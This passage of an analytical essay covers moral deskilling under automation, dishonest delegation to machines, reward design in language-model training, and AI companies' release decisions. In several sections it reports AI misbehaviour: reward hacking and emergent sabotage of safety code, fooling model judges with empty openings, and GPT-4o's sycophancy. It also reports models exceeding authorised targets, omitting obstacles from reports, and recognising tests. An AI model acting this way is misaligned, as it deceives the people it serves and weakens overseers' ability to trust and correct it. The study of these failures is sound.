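Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum (2021), in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, apply his distinction between reckoning and judgement to organisations. They worry that reckoning will replace people's judgement while people still believe they control the algorithms, and that this could change morality in fundamental and perhaps irreversible ways. In an article for MIT Sloan Management Review, they write that judgement draws on imagination, reflection and empathy as well as reasoning, and takes account of the social and historical context. People who rely on a calculation instead may check only whether the result is correct and stop asking what is right.

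Suppose a man owes a benefits agency A$3,000 and is dying. An official who reads his file and phones him will have to decide whether the agency should pursue him. If her screen instead shows only a confirmed debt of A$3,000 and a button that sends the notice, she can check the sum and find it correct. She may be as compassionate and experienced as ever, but she has no reason to ask whether the agency should pursue him.

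Too little time can also keep people from using their judgement. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes the US Army's Patriot missile system in the Iraq war, whose operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's proposals. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The displays were also confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training, so more time alone might not have saved the aircraft. Still, a veto is of little use to an operator who cannot work out in ten seconds whether she should use it.

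Moser and his colleagues argue their case without measurements, and their contrast between human judgement and computer reckoning somewhat flatters people. An official who applies a rule of thumb to her fortieth file of the day is reckoning too. A computer can also prompt judgement. If the screen had shown her that the man was in a hospice, she would probably have stopped to think, and she might never have found this out from a paper file. This kind of loss depends on what designers put on the screen and how much time they allow for reading it, and they can change both. The fear that the damage is irreversible is more plausible if people also lose the ability to judge.

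### Moral skill and practice

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, bases her account of that loss on Aristotle, who held that people acquire virtues by practice. A child learns honesty by telling the truth, at first by copying someone honest. With enough practice she also learns whom to tell, when, and how much. Aristotle called this ability to see what a particular situation requires *phronesis*, or practical wisdom.

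Vallor distinguishes moral skill from virtue. A soldier who knows how to treat a prisoner decently but does not, or does so only to impress an officer, has the skill but not the virtue. But a soldier without the skill will often treat the prisoner badly even if he means well. If automated weapons take over the decisions through which soldiers learn restraint, good intentions will not make up for the lost practice. She thinks the risk remains when a person supervises the weapon and can intervene, because a supervisor who rarely decides anything gets little practice.

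She also thinks that moral skill is valuable in itself. People regret the decline of handicrafts even when factories make good chairs, and she argues that losing moral skill would be far worse. This is a reason to object to automation even when it makes better decisions. Claimants might not find it persuasive, because they would presumably rather get the right decision from a machine than the wrong one from an official who is developing moral skill.

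Vallor presents moral deskilling as a risk. She writes that whether a technology causes any deskilling is "an empirical question" that depends on how people use it. Computers have relieved many office workers of filing and copying and left them with more demanding work. She also recalls that people in the 1920s feared the telephone would isolate them and destroy their capacity for moral interaction.

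Officials also practise moral judgement outside work, with their children, friends and neighbours, so a new computer system is unlikely to turn kind people into cruel ones. But some of what a good caseworker knows is specific to her job. She has learned that a claimant who agrees to everything on the phone may be frightened, and that a missing payslip often means the employer has gone out of business. She could learn this only by dealing with claimants. An experienced official may keep this knowledge for years after the agency automates its checks, but one who joins afterwards may never acquire it.

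Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics in California, suggests that people could limit the loss by saving their moral effort for hard cases. He compares this to flying, where pilots use the autopilot for the uneventful parts but handle take-off and landing themselves, because these take the most skill and pilots may need that skill in an emergency. But a hard moral case, unlike a landing, can look routine until somebody reads the file. An agency that sends only the difficult files to its staff therefore needs a way to recognise them. If it selects them by the size of the debt, the dying man's A$3,000 debt will go to the computer.

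### What the colonoscopy study measured

The best-known recent evidence of people losing a skill through using AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks likely growths on the screen. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software in the three months after.

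A drop of six percentage points in three months would be a very fast loss of skill. However, the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the clinics did many more examinations in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed or the patients healthier. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the earlier rate, although such software has generally helped doctors find more growths in trials. Something other than skill had therefore probably changed as well, and lost skill may account for less than the full six points.

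Moral judgement, like finding a growth, depends partly on noticing. An official can't take a claimant's fear into account unless she notices it, and she may get worse at noticing if a computer does most of the looking. Research that Cummings cites also links heavy automation to loss of skill in other kinds of work. This makes moral deskilling plausible, but the measured losses are in other skills, so the case for it still rests largely on inference.

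The theory is also harder to test, because no laboratory can confirm that an official should have let a debt go in the way that one can confirm that a growth is an adenoma. Researchers could still test part of it by randomly assigning officials to work with or without automated checks for a year, then giving them all the same files. One file would contain a letter promising that the claimant need not report a payment, and another would contain a terminal diagnosis. If the officials who had worked with automated checks missed more of these details, they would have lost some of their ability to notice moral reasons. The test would not show whether they had become worse at deciding what to do about the reasons they noticed.

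### Responsibility for one step

Even an official who notices that something is wrong may think it is not her business. In *Modernity and the holocaust*, the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman (1989) gave an influential explanation of how organisations encourage this attitude. He argued that the Holocaust was consistent with modern civilisation rather than a breakdown of it. Every ingredient that made it possible was "normal", he wrote, because it fitted what modern societies value, including technical efficiency and good design. The killing depended on railway timetables, a chemical industry and competent managers.

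Bauman argued that when an organisation divides work finely enough, technical responsibility replaces moral responsibility. A railway clerk answers to his superior for keeping the trains on time. He never sees the passengers arrive, and many other people's work comes between his timetable and their deaths. He can therefore take pride in a good timetable without asking what it is for.

The agency that ran robodebt divided the work in a similar way, though the harm it did is not remotely comparable. One person matched the records, another programmed the averaging, a third dealt with the letters, and an outside company collected the money. Each could do the job well and regard the false debt as somebody else's decision.

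Historians have objected that distance can't explain the Holocaust by itself. German forces and their helpers shot well over a million of the victims at close range. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Christopher Browning describes a police battalion whose commander offered to excuse men from a massacre in the Polish village of Józefów in 1942. Only about a dozen of some 500 accepted at once, though the men could see exactly what they were about to do. Browning attributes much of their participation to conformity, which automation neither creates nor removes.

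Bauman's own evidence also limits the theory. He discusses Nechama Tec's study of people who rescued Jews, which found that class, education, religion and politics did not explain who helped. He takes this to mean that social conditions do not determine moral behaviour. If so, the division of labour makes it easier to ignore a wrong but does not force anyone to ignore it. Colleen Taylor, for example, was responsible for only a small part of robodebt but still wrote to the head of the department.

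A computer can add to this distance because people may treat it as the one who decided. Cummings calls this a "moral buffer", a layer between people and the consequences of their actions that helps them feel less responsible. Cummings's medical example is APACHE, a program that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only to inform doctors, and its predictions are more accurate for groups than for individual patients. But it has a good record and doctors are overworked, so Cummings fears that its estimate could become the default. A doctor could then tell herself that the computer had decided to turn off the life support. Cummings does not report that this has happened.

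Her evidence for the buffer is mostly indirect. In one study she cites, Batya Friedman and Lynette Millett interviewed 29 male computer science students and found that they held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. This is a small and unusual group. People can also blame a computer without blaming themselves any less, as a driver might blame both his brakes and his own speed.

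Cummings also draws on Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. When the victim was in another room, 35% of participants refused to go on to the strongest shock, compared with 60% when he was in the same room and 70% when they had to press the victim's hand onto the shock plate. These results support the idea that distance weakens restraint, though the distance was physical and no computer was involved. An official who sends debt notices from a paper list is just as far from the claimant as one who uses a screen.

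People may recover some sense of responsibility if they have to explain themselves. Cummings reports an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) in which participants flew a simulated aircraft with a computer's help. Those who had to justify their strategy and results followed wrong advice less often, missed fewer problems that the computer had failed to flag, and performed better overall. The experiment measured care, which is only part of moral responsibility, but it suggests that an organisation can counteract the buffer fairly easily.

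Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people tend to make less effort when they share a task. On this view, automation could strengthen responsibility, since 20 soldiers have fewer colleagues to pass responsibility to than 2,000 do. But she thinks people may treat the computer as a member of the group and pass responsibility to it, and she calls for more research on this.

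### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested more directly whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them. They ran 13 experiments, with more than 8,000 participants according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The first experiments used a standard test of honesty, in which a participant privately sees a die roll, reports the result, and earns one cent per point reported. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns 35 cents on average, and one who always reports a six earns 60. Other researchers have found that behaviour in this task predicts dishonesty elsewhere, such as travelling without a ticket.

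The researchers assigned 597 people at random to four ways of reporting:

| Way of reporting | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Personally | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Rules for a machine | Stated which number the machine should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data for a machine | Chose one of three sets of examples: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
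| A goal for a machine | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate in this way or report for themselves. About half delegated, whichever method the researchers offered, and their results were nearly the same as in the first study. The first study is better evidence about the methods, because people who choose to delegate may differ from those who don't. But the second suggests that people did not cheat merely because the researchers made them use a machine.

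A participant who cheats by writing rules has to state the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six when the die shows a one. With the dial, she can ask for profit and leave the lying to the machine. Köbis and colleagues argue that this lets her cheat without seeing herself as dishonest. An organisation that sets a numerical target protects its managers in the same way, because they can ask for more savings without telling anyone to send out a false debt notice.

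Vagueness cannot explain the whole effect, because honesty fell from 95% to 75% even among people who wrote explicit rules. The researchers had not expected this. Acting through a machine may itself create some distance, or it may be easier to write one dishonest rule than to lie ten times.

The 15% honesty rate is close to what chance would produce. The dial had seven settings and only one asked for accuracy alone, so people who turned it at random would have appeared honest about 14% of the time. A random choice among the three sets of training data would have given 33%. The difference in the number of options may therefore have made the fall in honesty look steeper than it was. But participants were clearly not choosing at random, because between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose maximum profit, compared with the one in six expected by chance. Changing the dial's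 labels made little difference, and the findings also held when the researchers analysed the numbers reported instead of sorting people into groups. The reason for this behaviour is less certain, because participants' answers about their moral emotions showed no clear pattern.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. They asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, close to the share among people who wrote rules. There was no evidence that people who had to put their request into words asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans, which is an important limit on the result.

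A fourth study found a small difference between how much income people wanted machines and human agents to declare for tax. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed a 35% tax on it, which went to the Red Cross. On average they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%. Köbis and colleagues note that a difference of two percentage points could add up to a lot of lost tax across a whole country.

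People obeyed requests to cheat much less often than language models did. The researchers recruited 975 people to act on the written instructions in the die-roll task and paid them extra for doing as they were told. In both tasks, many people refused to cheat fully even though refusing cost them money. According to the Max Planck Institute, people obeyed requests to cheat fully 42% of the time in the die-roll task and 26% in the tax task, while GPT-4 obeyed 93% and 61% of the time. When the researchers tested four models on the die-roll requests, Llama 3.3 obeyed 79% of them, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each obeyed 98%. The gap between people and models remained when each received instructions written for the other, so the wording did not cause it.

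An employee who receives a dishonest instruction normally uses their own conscience to decide whether to follow it. If a company gives the work to a machine that obeys, it loses this second moral judgement, even if the people in charge are no worse than before. The machine can also carry out far more instructions than one employee could.

Designers can restore some of this resistance with a warning, but Köbis and colleagues found that it had to be specific. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective than a message, added after the user's instructions, that the model was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. GPT-4 was an exception and mostly refused after any of the warnings. The person writing a specific warning has to foresee the wrong, whereas a human agent can recognise one that nobody warned her about.

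These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since released several newer generations, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models behave. The fall in honesty from 95% to 15% doesn't depend on any language model, because the first two studies used none. Those studies show that a vague goal makes it easier to do wrong on one occasion, but they measured people over a few minutes with a few cents at stake, so they can't show that years of working this way would change someone's character. After trying the alternatives, 74% of the participants in the last two studies said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

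### Whether automation frees time for judgement

Defenders of automation can reply that taking over mundane work gives people more time to think, which was the argument for Project Maven. Green himself makes part of this case when he points out that few people in rich countries can now grow their own food, but specialisation has freed them to do more complex work.

In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), Vallor accepts that automation has in the past eventually created new areas in which people could develop expertise, but she doubts that this will continue. She expects machine expertise, or something that looks like it, to become a cheaper and more attractive substitute for human expertise, and thinks economic and political conditions may break the earlier pattern. Her forecast is uncertain, since earlier predictions that machines would leave people with nothing difficult to do have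 often been wrong.

Robodebt is a partial test of this reply. It relieved staff of much of their checking, but the department wanted them to send recipients to the website, not spend the time on difficult cases. With Maven, the Army later set a goal for the number of decisions. Both cases count against the reply, but they are in this literature because critics thought something had gone wrong. A fair test would introduce the same software in many offices, keep the workload fixed in a randomly chosen half, and record what staff did with the hours they saved.

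People may also spend the saved time on the wrong cases for learning. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate, which are often the hardest, and takes away the easier work they used to practise on. An official who sees only disputed debts gets plenty of difficult cases, but she may forget what an ordinary file looks like and then find it harder to tell when one is unusual.

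The effect on moral judgement depends largely on workload. Suppose an official spends two hours on each file and closes 20 in a 40-hour week, and new software saves her half an hour per file. She has ten extra hours a week to phone people and think if the agency still expects 20 files, but only one if it raises her quota to 26.

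## How AI companies build and release their systems

AI companies use numerical targets to build their products as well as to sell them. During training, a computer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to raise the score. Before a release, managers compare test results, and reviewers look for ways a new feature could hurt somebody. The companies' own documents, some of them leaked, show in some detail how they make these decisions.

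### Answers that a program can check

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then usually trains it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question, each answer receives a score called a reward, and a training program changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For several years, the reward mostly came from a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer.

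Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces that second model with a program that checks the answer. Nathan Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI introduced the name in *Tulu 3* (2024). If a maths problem has the answer 42, the program looks for 42 at the end of the model's working. For a coding task, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests. A right answer typically scores 1 and a wrong one 0.

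In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a training method that compares a group of answers to one question. Suppose the model answers a problem 16 times and is right four times. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The training program subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so a right answer counts as +1.73 and a wrong one as −0.58. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every answer counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, this way without first showing it worked examples, and its accuracy on a difficult American school maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

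These checks are quick, take little computing power, and give the same result whoever runs them, so a developer can repeat them millions of times. But if someone asks a model how to tell her dying father that she is getting divorced, no program can compare the reply with a correct one, so this kind of training can't use her question. Developers do train models on such questions by other means, and practice in mathematical reasoning may help with other problems. Still, a developer with limited computing power has a good reason to use it where the reward is reliable. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in its reasoning training partly because the model being trained may find ways to exploit them.

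The DeepSeek report also contains a small example of omission. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct final answers and for following the required format, but not for reasoning that people could follow. The model's reasoning was often hard to read and switched between languages. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. Performance fell slightly, which the company accepted because people preferred readable text. Anyone who read the output could see this problem, and part of it was easy to count, whereas tactless advice to a grieving daughter is harder to spot.

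A program can also check the wrong thing. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a model in training had learned to game the tests on its code by ending the program early so that some of them never ran. The developers could fix this bug once they saw it. But Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that a model that learns to cheat can also start to behave badly in ways that no test rewarded. Its researchers gave a model documents that described ways of cheating on coding tests, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model cheated regularly, they asked it to work on code for safety research, and it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

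The researchers had made cheating easy to learn, so 12% is not an estimate for ordinary training. They also found that if they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the bad behaviour mostly did not spread.

### Rubrics and model judges

Researchers have tried to extend this kind of training to questions without a checkable answer by listing what a good answer should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had a language model write a list of criteria for each question, using a reference answer as a guide. Another model checks which criteria an answer meets. In one version, each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

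Suppose a man asks about chest pain, and the answer is graded on three criteria. It should tell him to call an ambulance (weight 1.0), ask what medicines he takes (0.7) and use plain language (0.3). An answer that mentions the ambulance and uses plain language, but doesn't ask about medicines, earns 1.3 ÷ 2.0, or 0.65. If it also reassures him because he sounds frightened, it still earns 0.65, because no criterion covers reassurance. The theorem on omitted attributes suggests that training will remove the reassurance if it competes with the listed criteria, for example because the judge gives short answers higher scores.

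Gunjal and colleagues compared training with rubrics to training in which a judge gave each answer a single mark without one. Rubrics improved results on HealthBench, a medical test, by up to roughly 30% in relative terms. This is progress, but HealthBench also uses rubrics and a model judge, so it rewards the same kind of answer as the training. Doctors wrote its criteria, which makes it a better test than most, though it can't show whether patients would be healthier. The most successful version of the method gave the judge the whole list of criteria and asked for one overall mark instead of adding up the weights, which left some of the weighing to the judge.

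Language models used to judge answers also make mistakes. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues describe a training run that collapsed because the model had learned to write only an opening phrase, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step, which the judge often marked as correct. Some judges accepted a lone colon. The researchers largely fixed this by training a new judge on thousands of empty openings labelled as wrong, which was possible because the failure was obvious. A judge that scores confident answers slightly too high would not make a training run collapse, and developers might never notice the error.

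Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, acknowledges a bias of this kind in its report on the model *Kimi K2* (2025). The model judged its own answers to open-ended questions by rules the company had written. One rule, meant to stop flattery, bars answers from opening with praise for the user or the question, and another bars them from explaining why they are good. Moonshot warns that the rules may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, partly because they discourage the model from qualifying what it says.

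In all these cases, developers measure something they care about through an imperfect proxy. Better rubrics will cover more of it, and Wang and Huang's 2026 model implies that this reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it. Somebody still has to choose the criteria, and that person may never see the conversations in which the rubric misses something important.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

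On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. The company withdrew it within days and explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for correct, helpful and safe answers, and how it weights them affects how the models behave. One update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks each change had looked beneficial by itself.

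Giving user feedback more weight in training could make ChatGPT flatter people without anyone deciding that it should. As an invented example, suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If each has half the weight, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5.

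Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. It also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. Both sets of results looked good. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy.

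OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly named sycophancy. Managers had to choose between the testers' impressions and the results, and released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said the testers had noticed a problem that its measurements had missed.

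The decision looks like an extreme case of quantification fixation, since no one had put a number on the testers' unease. But it was harder for the managers than it seems in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and people whose job is to notice changes in tone will probably dislike something about most of them. OpenAI did not report how often the testers' doubts had been unfounded. If the testers had objected to every update, the managers could have learned very little from their objection to this one.

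OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in its release process, though it could have. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had already tested several models for it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), and found that people sometimes prefer a persuasive, flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk, and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. More work could therefore have supplied the missing test. The testers' unease was a different problem, because managers knew about it and overruled it.

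OpenAI acknowledged that the updated GPT-4o had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes to Bloomberg a report that a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and received them. The exchange is good evidence of what the model would write to someone with an eating disorder, but this user didn't have one. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people the update harmed. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, later sued the company over his conversations with GPT-4o, but he died two weeks before the update, so it can't have contributed to his death.

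OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In its longer account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a proxy or a tester's impression and the user tests looked good.

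OpenAI soon acted on the first promise. While training GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. In the model's system card, a safety report published with it in August 2025, OpenAI reported preliminary measurements showing that sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users than with the latest GPT-4o, and 75% less common among paying users. But many users complained that the new model was cold, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. Some who complained presumably missed the flattery. Others may have lost encouragement that did them good, and a score for sycophancy may not distinguish such encouragement from flattery.

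The second promise is harder for outsiders to check, because a tester's impression matters most when every number is favourable and the company is ready to launch.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety involved a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

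According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain also said that the model had improved on "laziness", meaning giving up when a task became hard. The two results may be connected, because a model that has learned not to give up will look for another way round an obstacle, and the obstacle is sometimes a deliberate restriction. If so, OpenAI had to weigh persistence against restraint, and it could do so because it had tests for both.

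OpenAI built at least one of those tests only after July 2026, when hundreds of its agents, AI systems that act autonomously, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a cybersecurity exercise. The test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model released that September, that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI also began to require models to pass an alignment evaluation, a check for unintended behaviour, before its own staff could use them.

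In April 2025 OpenAI went ahead with a launch despite objections from people who couldn't say exactly what was wrong. In September 2026 it cancelled a launch because of results from named, scored evaluations, even though it had a great deal to gain from going ahead. The cancellation is encouraging, but it doesn't test the promise to block a release on a tester's impression alone.

Outside pressure may also have contributed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* mentions a Senate hearing on rogue AI due that week and a motion by Florida's attorney general to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. Neither Jain's published remarks nor these news reports give the model's scores or the level it had to reach, so outsiders can't tell whether it narrowly missed or whether OpenAI would have released it under less pressure.

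The successor makes the standard look less firm. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was just days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The newsletter thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses these omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception".

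An employee who says that a job is finished without mentioning the part she couldn't do has a fault similar to the one that helped to stop GPT-6.1. This time, OpenAI had measured the problem, disclosed it and released the model anyway. That may have been reasonable if the increase was small or the other results were much better. But OpenAI still had to judge how much dishonesty was acceptable in exchange for more useful work, and the test did not settle that question.

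Test results may also become less informative. According to thezvi's account of the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. A score of 0% for exceeding its authority would mean less if the model behaved differently in ordinary use.

### Thresholds written in advance

Many AI companies now publish frameworks that state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

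The companies argue that thresholds set in advance resist commercial pressure better than judgements made at launch. When managers set a threshold, they don't yet know which product it will delay or how much that will cost. If a model later crosses it, a safety researcher doesn't have to persuade them that the danger matters, because they have already agreed that it does. A tester who can only say that a model feels wrong still has to persuade them a week before the launch. The GPT-4o testers failed to do so, which is evidence for the companies' view.

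A threshold can work even when the measurement is uncertain. In August 2026, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous, OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. A person with good judgment might have done the same without a threshold, but would have had no published commitment to point to.

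The companies write these rules themselves, however, and can remove risks from them. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion and manipulation as a category of severe risk to assess before release. It said it would instead address them through its terms of use and by monitoring how people used its products. Fortune (2025) quotes Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called this a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Another researcher, who asked not to be named, found the change reasonable, partly because manipulation is hard to evaluate before a model is in use.

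That second argument is sensible about testing, but it also shows how a framework can drop a danger because it is hard to measure. The GPT-4o update came out less than two weeks later. The old category would probably not have caught its flattery, since the category mainly covered changing people's beliefs, and flattery usually reinforces the beliefs they already have. OpenAI's revised framework also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so commercial pressure could still weaken those requirements.

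Even firm frameworks leave a lot to the judgement of the people who apply them. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. They had different models and safeguards, so both may have been right. But someone still had to decide what counted as good enough, and the frameworks' thresholds were supposed to restrain that kind of informal judgement.

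### Automated risk review at Meta

A threshold works only if someone first asks the right question about a product. At Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, human reviewers did most of this work. They considered whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm children or help false and abusive content spread, and a team could not launch the feature until they approved it. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, deliberately imposed part of this delay through a 2019 settlement that requires Meta to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch.

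On 31 May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and how the team had to address them. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements. Human review would no longer be routine before a launch, though a team could still ask for it.

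Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it audited them, and that it would still use human expertise for new and complex problems. But NPR's documents showed the company considering automation for sensitive areas such as AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly evaluate them on privacy. He thought that self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

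Suppose a team at Meta builds a feature that shows users which of their friends are nearby. The questionnaire asks whether the feature collects new data, and the team truthfully answers no, because the app already records everyone's location. A reviewer who had worked with victims of domestic violence might ask what happens when one of the friends is a former partner, but she never sees the project, so she never asks. If Meta later adds her question to the form, every team will have to answer it, which covers more projects than one reviewer could, but she has to think of the question first.

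Meta's defence has some merit, because most changes to an app are trivial and a tired reviewer may approve the hundredth one without reading it. Human approval has also failed badly. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, along with the company's chief ethicist. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A fixed ban on such conversations would have protected children better than the people who approved the rules did.

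In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of it, told staff in a memo that automated reviews had produced more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes than manual ones, and that the company no longer needed as many people in some roles. He may well be right about compliance, which means meeting a listed set of requirements, but the reviewers had also looked for dangers not yet on the list. To find out whether Meta has lost that ability, someone would have to give the same sample of projects to experienced reviewers and to the automated system, and count the serious risks each missed.

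## When calculation decides better than people do

Meta's claim that automated reviews were more accurate than manual ones fits more than 70 years of psychological research comparing calculation with expert judgement. On most of the tasks studied, calculation did at least as well as the experts, often with a formula simple enough to work out by hand. Anyone who wants to keep a person's judgement in a decision therefore has to show that it adds something useful.

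### Formulas against experts

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who also treated patients, started the debate with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He collected about 20 studies comparing how well professionals and statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a trainee would pass a course. The formulas did at least as well as the professionals in all but one study.

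Meehl also described the best case for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula correctly gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg, which the formula doesn't measure, should ignore the prediction. But people tend to see such exceptions too often. If they also overrule the formula because the professor has a cold, or because the film sounds dull, they may be wrong more often than the formula would have been. Whether people should be free to overrule it depends on how often they are right when they do.

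In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared formulas with the judgment of professionals. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the professionals were clearly better in 6% to 16%. The professionals' experience made no consistent difference. They did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, although an interview is where one would expect to learn about a broken leg.

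Employers get similar results. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues reported in 2013 that when experts combined information about job applicants in their heads, their ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with later job performance (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). When a formula combined the information, the correlation was 0.44. That is still not high, so an employer who uses the formula will turn away many good people.

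### Why crude formulas do well

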